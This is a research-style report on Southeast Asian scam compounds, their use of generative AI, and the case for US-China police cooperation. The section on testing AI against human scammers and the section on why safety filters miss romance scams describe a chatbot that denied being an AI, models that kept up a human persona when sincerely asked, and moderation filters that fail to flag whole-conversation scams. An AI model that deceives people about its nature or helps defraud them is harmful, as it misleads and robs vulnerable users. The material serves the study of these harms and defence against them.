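# AI-enabled industrial fraud as a test of cooperation between the United States and China

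## How industrial scam operations work and whom they rob

Industrial scam operations are criminal businesses, with managers, shifts and daily targets, that steal money from strangers over the internet. Many of them work from scam compounds, or scam centres, which are guarded sites or offices where large numbers of workers commit online fraud, often because traffickers brought them there and guards will not let them leave. Most of the compounds are in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and Chinese-speaking crime groups run many of them. Their first victims were mostly Chinese, but they now also rob Americans, Europeans, Koreans and others. They have begun to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices or video on request.

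The governments of China and the United States trust each other on very little, but they are chasing many of the same criminals. Some people think this makes fraud a good first test of whether the two can work together against dangers that involve AI. Others consider Beijing an unsafe partner, or expect sanctions and coalitions without China to achieve more.

China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, handles scam cases and also sends working groups abroad. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects victims' reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, announced in November 2025, brings together federal prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service to pursue scam compounds in Southeast Asia and their leaders.

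### One fraud from the first message to the last fee

Compounds run many kinds of fraud. One of the most lucrative is pig butchering, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The name comes from the Chinese expression *shā zhū pán*, which refers to fattening a pig before slaughter. Since 2024, Interpol has recommended the term "romance baiting" instead, because it thinks the older name shames victims and discourages them from coming forward.

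The first contact is a text message, an approach on social media, an advertisement or a match on a dating app. The scammer then quickly moves the conversation to a private messaging platform, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), where the dating site's moderators cannot see it. For some weeks the scammer does not ask for money, but asks about work, family and savings to build a financial profile of the target. The scammer also takes up as much of the target's attention as possible, so that friends and relatives who might recognise the pattern hear little about it. One worker can keep many such friendships going at once. A compound in Laos gave each of its workers about ten phones.

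Then the new friend casually mentions investing, claiming to have done well in cryptocurrency or gold, or to know a group of industry insiders who share tips. The victim opens an account on a website or app that looks like a trading platform, buys real cryptocurrency elsewhere and sends it to the address the site supplies. The scammers control the site, so they can display any profits they choose. They often let the victim take out a small sum early on, which costs them little and reassures the victim that the money can be withdrawn.

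The victim then makes large deposits, and if they run short of money, the scammers offer loans, which are as fictitious as the profits. Since January 2024 the FBI and the Secret Service have run Operation Level Up, which identifies people in the middle of such frauds and warns them. In 2025 the agencies reached 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings and a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They referred 38 people to specialists for suicide intervention.

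Victims usually discover the fraud when they ask for their money back. The scammers demand taxes and fees before releasing anything, then vanish once the victim has paid. Some victims then hear from a fake law firm that offers to recover the loss for a fee.

Launderers pass the stolen cryptocurrency through chains of wallets, swap it for other coins and cash it out through brokers who take a commission. The longer a victim takes to notice the fraud, the harder the money is to recover. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers froze 58% of the money in the cases it took up in 2025. But only 64 of the 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over were investment frauds, which victims tend to notice after months rather than hours.

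Some intermediaries live in the victims' own country. In 2026 the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans* described people in the United States who took bank transfers from victims, promised to invest the money in digital assets, and sent it to bank accounts in Cambodia. At least $1.3 million went to the founder of a casino company there. Eight people have pleaded guilty, and one, Daren Li, removed his ankle monitor and fled the country. Casinos are the other main channel for the money, and the Treasury states that nearly all major compounds in Cambodia have ties to a casino.

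Launderers also advertise online. *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*, a news item from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that the Cambodian online marketplace Huione Guarantee offered criminals both fraud tools and laundering services, and that experts put its transactions at more than $24 billion over four years. The messaging service Telegram blocked the marketplace in 2025. Syndicates now also sell one another services such as recruitment and trafficking, according to *Crime Justice Trends Quartely* (2026), a bulletin of the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI.

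### A compound as a business

A person can profit from a scam compound without running any frauds. According to the US Treasury, which sanctioned him, the Cambodian senator Kok An acts as a landlord. It says his company Crown Resorts owns casinos and other buildings in several Cambodian cities, where criminal groups rent space, and a second company of his supplies uniformed guards and holds the casino licences. A sanctions listing is an administrative decision, not a court verdict, and part of this one rests on the reports of people who escaped or left the sites. Still, the arrangement it describes explains why a compound can stay in business after scammers are arrested. The landlord keeps the building, the guards and the licence, and finds new tenants.

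Inside, the tenants' managers run the frauds, and recruiters find workers by advertising jobs in technology or customer service. When applicants arrive, the operators take their passports and hold the workers captive through debt bondage, beatings and threats of forced prostitution. Some workers have reported having to steal from strangers to repay the cost of their own abduction. Managers set each worker a daily quota of people to message and use violence to punish those who miss it.

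UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026), a summary of findings by the UN human rights office, cites estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia. By March 2025 traffickers had taken people from 66 countries into scam centres. Not everyone is there by force. The Standard's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to US$114 bn in 2025* (2026) reports that recruiters still advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and Swedish, although AI translation has made foreign victims easier to reach. Delphine Schantz, the regional head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), called the line between victims and willing criminals "a bit of a thin distinction". Some workers who leave a raided compound take their training home and sell it to local gangs, including in Africa and the Balkans.

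Scam compounds could not last without protection. In Cambodia, tycoons and politicians protect them, and on Myanmar's border with Thailand, militias do. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported on US sanctions against operators in the town of Shwe Kokko, which the Treasury described as under the protection of an armed group, the Karen National Army. Crime bosses in the region often operate openly. UNODC noted in 2023 that some present themselves as legitimate businessmen or philanthropists and have alliances with officials. A foreign police force that wants to raid a compound therefore has to win over or pressure people who may be profiting from it.

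### From Taiwan to the Mekong and beyond

Ivan Franceschini, Ling Li and Mark Bo, who wrote the first comprehensive account of the Southeast Asian scam industry, trace it to phone fraud in Taiwan in the 1990s. In 2009 Taiwan and China agreed to fight crime together, and by 2011 the police had arrested more than 1,600 fraud suspects. Many of the remaining Taiwanese groups moved to Southeast Asia. This was an early case of displacement, in which a crackdown moves crime to other places, victims or methods instead of reducing it.

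The buildings that house the scam operations were built for gambling. In the early 2000s syndicates from China and Taiwan went into offshore betting, and they later built casino enclaves in border towns and special economic zones. UNODC (2024) found extensive evidence of organised crime in these places. When the COVID-19 pandemic kept gamblers away, the owners used their rooms, guards, recruiters and payment channels for online fraud instead, first in Cambodia, then in Laos and in Myanmar, where civil war after the 2021 coup left much of the borderland to armed groups. Pig butchering had already been going on inside China since 2016 or earlier. As Chinese police pressure grew, the syndicates looked for victims who spoke other languages.

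UNODC (2025) reported that scam groups were expanding outside their home region to hedge against crackdowns there. Africanews' *UN warns on global crime expansion* (2025) lists Nigeria, Zambia and Angola among the countries where police have raided such operations, and reports that a Taiwanese gang trafficked more than 40 Malaysians to Peru. Compounds with trafficked workers have also been found in the United Arab Emirates, and the syndicates have reached some Pacific islands.

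### How much money, and whose

The published loss figures differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury, from a US government estimate | 2024 | at least $10 billion | Americans' losses to scam operations in Southeast Asia |
| FBI, all complaints | 2025 | $20.9 billion | Every kind of internet crime that people reported to IC3 |
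| FBI, cryptocurrency investment fraud | 2025 | $7.2 billion | Reported losses to fake crypto investments, wherever the scammers were |
| UNODC | 2023 | $18–37 billion | Losses of victims in East and Southeast Asia |
| UNODC, as The Standard reported | 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion | Losses of victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand |
| UN human rights office, as UN Geneva reported | annual | about $64 billion | Worldwide revenue of the scam industry, $43.8 billion of it in the Mekong region |

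People most often misuse the FBI's total, because it combines losses from 1,008,597 complaints about everything from ransomware to fake charities. Some $3 billion of it is business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a company's email to redirect a payment. Another $2.1 billion is fake technical support, which the FBI pursues with the Indian police. Complainants outside the United States reported almost $1.6 billion of the total. The $7.2 billion for cryptocurrency investment fraud is a much closer measure of what the compounds steal, since the FBI attributes those scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour.

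Even that figure is probably too low. IC3 counts only what people report, and many victims of false romances are too ashamed to report the fraud or do not yet know about it. The 78% figure from Operation Level Up means that a year's complaints miss many of that year's thefts, though it does not measure how many victims never find out, because the agents were looking for frauds still in progress. IC3 also files each complaint under a single crime type, so some pig-butchering losses may be counted as romance fraud, a separate category that totaled $929 million in 2025.

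The Treasury does not explain how it arrived at its $10 billion estimate. In 2024 IC3 recorded $6.57 billion in all types of investment fraud and $672 million in romance fraud, about $7.2 billion together, and some of that had nothing to do with Southeast Asia. The estimate must therefore include unreported losses, other kinds of scam, or both. The Treasury also describes its figure as a 66% rise, which implies losses of about $6 billion in 2023, but AsiaNews (2025), citing UNODC, puts American losses to Southeast Asian centres that year at $4.4 billion. The $10 billion is good evidence of the scale of the losses, but the disagreement over 2023 makes it poor evidence of how fast they are growing.

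The UN's regional estimates leave out American victims, so they and the Treasury's figure cover different victims. Adding Australia and New Zealand explains only a small part of the growth in the UN estimates. The lowest estimate for 2025 exceeds the highest for 2023 by $51 billion, which would be about $1,500 for every person in those two countries. Either fraud has grown enormously or UNODC has changed how it allows for losses that victims never report. The human rights office's revenue figure is also hard to reconcile with these estimates. Scammers' revenue should roughly equal victims' losses, yet the office's figure of $64 billion for the whole world is less than UNODC's lowest figure for one region. Different years may account for some of the gap. In March 2026 the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, gave a much higher worldwide figure of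 about $1 trillion.

Chinese victims are the hardest to count, although UNODC lists China, South Korea and Taiwan as the region's heaviest losers, at billions of dollars each. The MPS publishes many figures on police work. Wang (2025), in *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results*, reported about 1.74 million solved cases since 2021, more than 2,000 fraud dens dismantled abroad and over 80,000 suspects captured. Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, adds that police solved 258,000 cases in 2025 and that the authorities have stopped or frozen 217 billion yuan ($32 billion) in suspected fraud payments since that year.

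These statements omit the number of frauds that victims reported and the amount they lost. The frozen money doesn't measure losses, because it includes only what the authorities caught. When the ministry does mention reported cases or losses, it tends to give percentages. For January to November 2022, China Daily's *Around 400,000 telecom, network fraud cases resolved* (2023) gives a 17.3% fall in reported cases but only a 1.3% fall in losses, which would mean that the average victim lost more. For 2025, according to China Daily, the ministry gave a single combined fall of 21.2% for fraud, theft and robbery.

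China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS) could publish more data on fraud. The Hong Kong government reports both cases and losses for its city, with 43,212 cases of deception and about HK$8.1 billion lost in 2025. Without the same figures from the MPS, its counts of solved cases are hard to interpret. Mainland police solved 391,000 cases in eleven months of 2022 and 258,000 in all of 2025, which could mean that there was less fraud to solve or that they solved a smaller share of it.

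## What generative AI has changed in scam operations

Most people in a scam compound spend their shifts typing messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the staffing of one company of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and figures that the company's personnel staff confirmed. About 87% of the staff looked for victims and kept up friendships with them. The other 13% handled the theft, laundering, computers and management. These percentages come from one company, but insiders from other compounds described the same division of labour.

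Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry on friendly conversation from a script. Security analysts saw scammers using ChatGPT to invent romantic partners within weeks of its release in November 2022. Scam compounds have since used AI at nearly every step of the fraud.

### From the invented profile to the fake job advert

Romance scammers have long used photographs taken from strangers' accounts, and a suspicious victim could sometimes find the real owner with a reverse image search. AI-generated pictures have no other copies to find, which is one reason profiles have become harder to check, according to *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The report adds that scammers also use AI to write the first messages in bulk. Choosing a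 character still takes some cunning. One survivor posed as a businesswoman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask much about it.

Scam compounds used to be limited by the languages their workers knew, but a worker can now write in one language and send the message in another. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to reach victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, and to give their drafts a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. A Kenyan man trafficked to KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, also asked ChatGPT for local expressions and answers to victims' detailed questions when he posed as a cattle rancher in Texas and a soybean grower in Alabama.

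AI helps most during the weeks workers spend chatting with a victim. They used to copy lines from a script, which worked badly when the victim said something unexpected. Now they paste in the victim's messages and get a draft reply that fits the conversation. This saves time, so each worker can keep up more friendships. Some companies let one worker answer many victims at once with generated replies, but Gressel and colleagues classed this as experimental, and fewer than 35% of the insiders they asked had seen it.

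Cloned voices are best known from scams that impersonate a relative in trouble. In July 2025 a Florida woman got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, crying and saying she needed $15,000 for bail. The caller had probably copied the voice from clips on social media. The Commission presents the case as part of the compounds' turn to AI, but it does not identify the caller. The case therefore illustrates what voice cloning can do, but is weaker evidence that the compounds use it. In a romance scam, a cloned voice lets a worker send voice messages that match the invented person.

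Victims also ask for video calls to check that the person in the photographs exists. Compounds sometimes hired a stand-in for these calls. Face-swapping software lets any worker take them, and at least three quarters of the insiders described such tools as routine, mostly for short calls that "verify" the persona. One supplier advertised in Chinese that it had installed face-swapping software in more than 1,000 compounds and would deliver anywhere in Cambodia. Gressel and colleagues identified only about 500 suspected sites in four countries, so the supplier may have been exaggerating or counting each company inside a compound.

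AI has changed the fake trading platforms less, because they were already cheap. A Chinese trafficking victim recalled that a copy of a trading site and its source code cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao. AI is more useful for making the supporting material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to make pictures of trading screens, passports, legal notices and share certificates. The scammers behind at least six fake recovery law firms, probably also in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to forge a New York State Bar Association membership card. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes a network of fake dating apps.

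The compounds also use AI to recruit and manage workers. The Poipet network generated social media adverts for "chatter" jobs that came with flights, meals, a room and a work permit. According to the Commission, traffickers also use AI to search social media for people who look vulnerable enough to accept such an offer. The Poipet network kept records in ChatGPT of workers' debts, pay deductions and punishments, and some of its conversations there mentioned escape attempts.

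### What AI companies found on their own services

The insiders described compounds they had already left, but AI companies can watch some of the work as it happens, because scammers use their products for daily business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published several such cases since early 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to translate and write comments for a pig-butchering network on Facebook, Instagram, X and the messaging app LINE. Many of its targets were American men in their forties who worked in medicine and posted about golf. *Scam operations* (2025) reports that by the autumn OpenAI had banned networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the criminals had mostly added AI to their existing methods rather than designing new schemes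 around it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case from early 2026, "Date Bait", in which an operation very likely based in Cambodia defrauded young men in Indonesia. It bought social media adverts for a fictitious dating agency and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the man wanted and sent him on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over, alongside automated messages. A "mentor" pressed the man to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. The scammers then collected one last, invented fee and blocked him.

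The same group used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each victim, with an estimate of how much the final payment could bring in, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI estimated that the operation defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not check their figures. It also thought that well-targeted adverts had done more to bring in victims than the AI-written text had.

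Scammers can get such tools without a compound or a software team. Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that sold AI help for romance scams, including pictures and replies aimed at victims in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Its channels were mostly in Chinese.

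These reports probably understate how widely compounds use AI. A company can report only the accounts it has noticed on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. The interviews suggest much wider use. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, used ChatGPT every day, and 30 of them mentioned orders to hide their location while doing so. The sample isn't random, since the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, but a unanimous result leaves little doubt that daily use is common.

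### Testing AI against human scammers

Gressel and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether AI could take over the friendship stage completely. Between 2022 and 2025, they had interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done the low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. No one had heard of a compound that had automated the whole stage, so the researchers built a program to do it.

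In one experiment, volunteers recruited around a university were told that they would spend a week getting to know two strangers. Of the 32 who began, 22 finished. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with both strangers for at least 15 minutes a day. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to converse and OpenAI's GPT-4o mainly to summarise earlier chats. It paused before answering, made small typing errors and went offline at night, as a person would. Both kept the conversation platonic and followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks.

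On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, a substitute for the moment when a scammer recommends a trading platform. When the AI asked, 46% of the volunteers installed the app, compared with 18% when the human asked. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and as a group they gave it higher trust scores than the human. A difference in trust scores that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

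The app result is weaker than the percentages suggest, because with only 22 volunteers they amount to about ten people complying with the AI and four with the human. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If one of the four complied only with the human, that rises to 7%. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred one to the other. The human partners were not real scammers, who have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The trust scores are better evidence, although two of the individual measures, including reliability, showed no clear difference. The experiment is good evidence that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week at least as well as a lightly trained person, but it did not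 test whether people would hand over their savings.

When the researchers revealed that one of the partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed differences they had not thought to question. At least one had asked the AI directly whether it was an AI and believed its denial. This kind of deception may become harder as people get used to the idea that a new online friend may be a program.

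### Why safety filters miss a romance scam

AI companies expect their models to admit that they are AI when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues gave the instructions from their experiment to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model five such questions, 20 times each. The models kept up the pretence of being human in all 300 answers.

Researchers tested three filters that AI companies offer for screening messages. Sending victims' real conversations to outside firms would have been unethical, so they had a model write 250 week-long romance scam conversations, and experts on these scams checked a sample. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance scams and Google's 1.6%. All of the romance scam flags were for the wrong reason; for example, a filter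 classified a tease about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The OpenAI and Google filters look for abusive language, but scammers in this phase are friendly. Llama Guard checks for fraud, but only in single messages, and a question about someone's day is harmless on its own. The researchers propose software that follows the whole conversation and reacts when quick intimacy turns into talk of investments.

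AI companies also have investigators, who can look at everything an account does. Much of what the Poipet network wrote was friendly messages that a filter would allow if it checked nothing else, but the same accounts also held fake passports and lists of workers' debts. Even so, OpenAI began investigating the network after a tip from WhatsApp.

Software that warns the potential victim is another defence. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models sorted 2,742 real messages into scams, legitimate messages and uncertain cases. The best model got 65% right, compared with 47% for answering "scam" every time. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, but the test used isolated messages and posts, and a pig-butchering scam can escape detection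 when its messages are judged separately. In workshops for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 specialists in online harms, including scams, expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later.

### Evidence that the change is small

Criminals outside the compounds seem to have gained much less. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied underground forums where people trade hacking tools and money-making schemes. They collected 97,895 discussions related to AI, from the release of ChatGPT to December 2025, read more than 3,000 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026. They found that AI had not turned beginners into capable hackers and had mainly saved skilled programmers some time. "Dark" chatbots for criminals drew a lot of excitement but were little used,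 and the makers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

Fraud was among the few areas where AI had caught on, along with spam websites and fake social media accounts. But even there, forum members complained that automated chats were easy to spot and that few people made a steady income. Some said that lonely men now talked to legitimate chatbots, leaving scammers with fewer victims. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. They also found that safety rules in the main chatbots slowed criminals down, since tricks to get around them often stopped working within days.

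Their evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, not from organised gangs. A lone forum member has to find victims, open accounts and launder the money, and a chatbot helps little with the last two. A compound already has people for all of these tasks and employs many chat workers, so it can gain far more from software that speeds up chatting. Safety rules also hinder a compound less, because romance scammers mostly ask a chatbot for warm replies or translations, while a hacker has to ask for something it should refuse.

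The compounds have not replaced their workers with AI, however. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in March 2026 that they mainly use AI to make human scammers more effective, and that it has not reduced trafficking into the compounds. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because forced labour was cheaper than paying for a model to conduct every conversation. They also said that managers would not trust AI with the final stage, in which a few senior scammers persuade the victim to pay.

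Chinese police also see AI-enabled crime as a growing problem. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) quotes a senior MPS official as saying that criminals use AI to fabricate identities and commit fraud, and that police are going after the groups that supply the technology. The only cases he counted, a little over 170 in the first half of 2026, concerned online rumours. The article gives no number for fraud.

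### Autonomous agents and live voices

The interviews and the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved quickly since. The newer systems that could matter most to compounds are agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, and voice software that works during a live call.

Hackers have already moved to agents. In most of the cyberattacks that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI did much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Scams had not clearly reached that point. The receptionist in Date Bait was a chatbot, but human workers took over part of the conversation before the larger payments. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found that agents in 2026 mostly did dull administrative work and ran fake accounts. Hacking may suit agents better because an agent can tell at once whether it has got into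 a computer and try again if it hasn't. A scammer may wait weeks to learn whether a victim will pay, and one odd message can drive the victim away.

Live AI-generated voice and video already work for short calls. One forum member claimed in early 2025 to answer customers in a voice cloned in real time, and to offer a live video call with a false face when someone insisted. The FBI has warned of criminals who do the same while posing as relatives or company executives. A reliable live voice would let scam compounds reach victims who prefer the telephone to typing, and would weaken the advice to call a new friend before trusting them.

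### What happens to the workforce

An example with invented numbers shows why AI can make workers more productive without emptying the compounds. Suppose a scam company keeps 6,000 conversations going and each chat worker can handle 20, so it needs 300 chat workers. It also has 15 closers, the senior scammers who talk victims into paying, and 30 managers, technicians and launderers. Chat workers make up 87% of its 345 staff, the same share as in the company in Myanmar. Now suppose AI lets each chat worker handle 60 conversations.

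| | Before AI | With AI, same number of victims | With AI, same number of chat workers | Chat almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per chat worker | 20 | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| Conversations in total | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Chat workers | 300 | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| Closers | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Other staff | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total staff** | **345** | **145** | **375** | **55** |

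If the company defrauds the same number of people as before, its staff falls by 58%. But it has little reason to stop at that number if it can sell three times as many fake investments. If it keeps all its chat workers, it triples its conversations, needs more closers, and ends up slightly larger than before. That would fit the Commission's finding that trafficking has not fallen, and UNODC's view that AI allows one scammer to defraud as many people as a whole team once did.

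Cheap labour delays full automation. Suppose a captive worker costs the company $600 a month in food, space and guards. If the worker handles 20 conversations, each costs $30 a month, and full automation saves money as soon as AI can run a conversation for less. If AI helps the worker handle 60, each costs only $10 plus the price of the AI. The same tools that could replace the workers therefore also make it cheaper to keep them. Full automation becomes the cheaper option if the price of AI keeps falling, or if police make captives more expensive to hold.

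Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on the compounds to push gangs towards automation, and they call the end result inevitable. That seems too strong, because the gangs could run out of victims, as some forum members think is already happening, or people could learn to distrust online friends. But a shift towards automation is plausible, and it matters a great deal to the police.

### Smaller sites and fewer witnesses

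A company of 345, most of them captives, needs dormitories, a canteen, guards, walls and an official willing to ignore it, all of which make it visible. Its workers also call their families and embassies, and those who get out describe the place to investigators, whose sanctions and raids depend on such accounts.

The 55 people in the last column could mostly be willing, well-paid workers. They wouldn't need guards and could work from a dozen flats in different cities or countries, with the invented personas and chat histories stored on a server elsewhere. A raid on the compound stops the whole business for a while, but a raid on one flat would take only four or five people and their phones, and the others could carry on with the same victims the next morning. Police would also have fewer escapees to tell them where the flats are.

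According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, people who once worked in Southeast Asian compounds already run small scam operations from flats and offices inside China, using translation software to court foreigners. Police in Jiangxi province arrested four men who were targeting Japanese victims this way from a single flat. AI only partly explains this shift. Many of these people came home with a criminal record and no other trade, and they ran little risk of punishment for defrauding foreigners. Still, the cases show that the business can survive without a compound.

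Dispersal would also have drawbacks for the gangs. A flat in a well-policed city has no militia or senator to protect it, so police can go in once they find it. The gangs would still need launderers, advertising accounts and senior scammers, which are harder to disperse than chat workers. They would also depend more on their AI supplier, which may be able to trace accounts across many flats after spotting one.

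For now, scam gangs often use American models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government was watching. As a result, companies in California hold some of the best evidence against Chinese-run gangs, out of reach of the Chinese police. The gangs could stop these companies from collecting evidence by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Forum members found these models slower and much less capable than commercial ones, but romance scams require far less capable models than hacking does.

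## The case for fraud as a first test of cooperation

Chinese police hold many fraud suspects whom American investigators cannot easily question. Supporters of cooperation think the two governments could trade what they know about the gangs while remaining rivals on almost everything else. Working together on fraud would also let each side see how the other behaves as a partner at little risk, since a failure would mostly mean wasted leads and lost cases.

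### Cooperation between parties that distrust each other

In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, the political theorist Russell Hardin says that one person trusts another when he thinks the other values their relationship enough to take his interests seriously. By this definition, the FBI would trust the MPS on fraud if it believed the ministry would look after American victims because it wanted the relationship to last.

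Cooperation without trust requires only that each side gains from taking part and can check what the other has done. *Cooperation Without Trust?* (Cook, Hardin and Levi, 2005) gives everyday examples. People in a small community keep agreements to protect their reputations, business partners rely on the state to enforce contracts, and an employer can give a worker great responsibility while monitoring the work. The book also argues that distrust can help, because people who expect to be cheated build safeguards. For example, the founders of the United States set up checks and balances because they distrusted government.

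No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China on police work, so the agreement would have to depend on monitoring and the prospect of future gains.

Rivalry does not rule out cooperation. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) defines cooperation as governments adjusting their policies to each other, often after bargaining and sometimes under threat. They have reason to do this only where their policies clash or might clash. The book distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which governments help each other simply by pursuing their own goals, and from discord, in which each sees the other's policies as an obstacle and neither adjusts.

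Fraud can produce discord rather than harmony, even though the arrest of any scammer seems to help everyone, because good police work in each country can push scammers to target the other. Charles Morrison observes in *Can China and the US work together on scams and fentanyl?*, which the think tank Pacific Forum published before an Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025, that China has mainly tried to protect its own citizens. This has encouraged scammers to look for countries with weaker defences, including the United States.

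### Why start with fraud

Both countries have many victims. Chinese victims reported $5.7 billion in pig-butchering losses to the police in 2020, and Americans reported at least $2.57 billion to the FBI in 2022, according to *Why the US and China Should Work Together*, a 2024 essay in The Diplomat. The years differ, so the figures don't show which country lost more. Morrison estimated that Americans lost $10–12.5 billion in 2024, or 13–25% of an estimated $50–75 billion in total. Chinese citizens also care about the people held in the compounds. In January 2025 a young Chinese actor disappeared in Thailand on his way to a supposed job, and the outcry on Chinese social media threatened Thailand's tourism. Thai police quickly found him.

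The criminals are also private gangs that work for themselves. If American investigators traced a cyberattack to a Chinese intelligence service, asking Chinese police for help would achieve little, because the police would have to act against their own government. Pig-butchering gangs may still have protectors in the countries where they operate, and Morrison wants the campaign to reach those protectors even if they are government officials. China would find that harder, since by his account it tries not to damage its relations with the host countries. The argument is therefore stronger for cases against the gangs than for cases against the officials who protect them.

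Both countries treat fraud as a crime. This matters because police are usually reluctant to help a foreign force pursue something their own law allows, and Chinese law punishes political activity that American law protects. The two countries have no extradition treaty, but they have recently returned fugitives to each other, including people suspected of serious violence, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026).

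Much of the useful information isn't secret. A victim's complaint may contain the address of a fake trading site, the scammer's phone number and the cryptocurrency wallet that received the money. Sharing these reveals nothing to Chinese police about how American intelligence agencies work. But some cases require information that is harder to share. Stephen Olson, of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said in China Daily's *Joint efforts urged to fight scam networks* (2026) that American and Chinese interests align on scams, but that the tools for fighting them, such as data access and surveillance, are sensitive. The FBI can safely pass on a scam compound's address if it came from a victim, but if it came from an intercepted call, sharing it might reveal that the FBI was listening.

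Police can also count arrests, seized money and freed workers, so both governments can see within months whether their work has produced anything. But these counts measure police activity, and a raid that drives a gang to the next town can produce counts as high as one that ends it. The two governments also don't always agree on the counts. After their joint raids in Dubai in 2026, the MPS announced 276 arrests and the FBI announced 300. The governments would learn more by recording what happened to each lead, including whether the partner replied, how long it took and whether anyone acted.

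Finally, small successes can make the next case easier, because officers who have worked several cases together know whom to call and what a request must contain. Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, described such a progression in Global Times' *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026). He said American and Chinese police used to work together mainly on drugs and illegal migration, mostly by exchanging information, but have since added online fraud and crimes against children and begun limited joint operations. Wu also said that this work shrinks when Washington puts more pressure on China, so procedures alone do not protect it from politics.

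### How far supporters would go

FBI director Kash Patel makes the narrowest case. *Exclusive-Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with him, quotes him as saying that the FBI is "extremely mindful of their adversarial approach" and that China and Russia will not stop. He thinks the FBI should still work with them when this brings "wins for America". Its working groups with China cover cyber fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and fugitives, and Patel says the two countries share information only on these subjects and only when both sides contribute. He adds that the FBI vets Chinese visitors and that its closest intelligence partners remain Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Patel describes cooperation that depends very little on trust, although he is defending his own programme.

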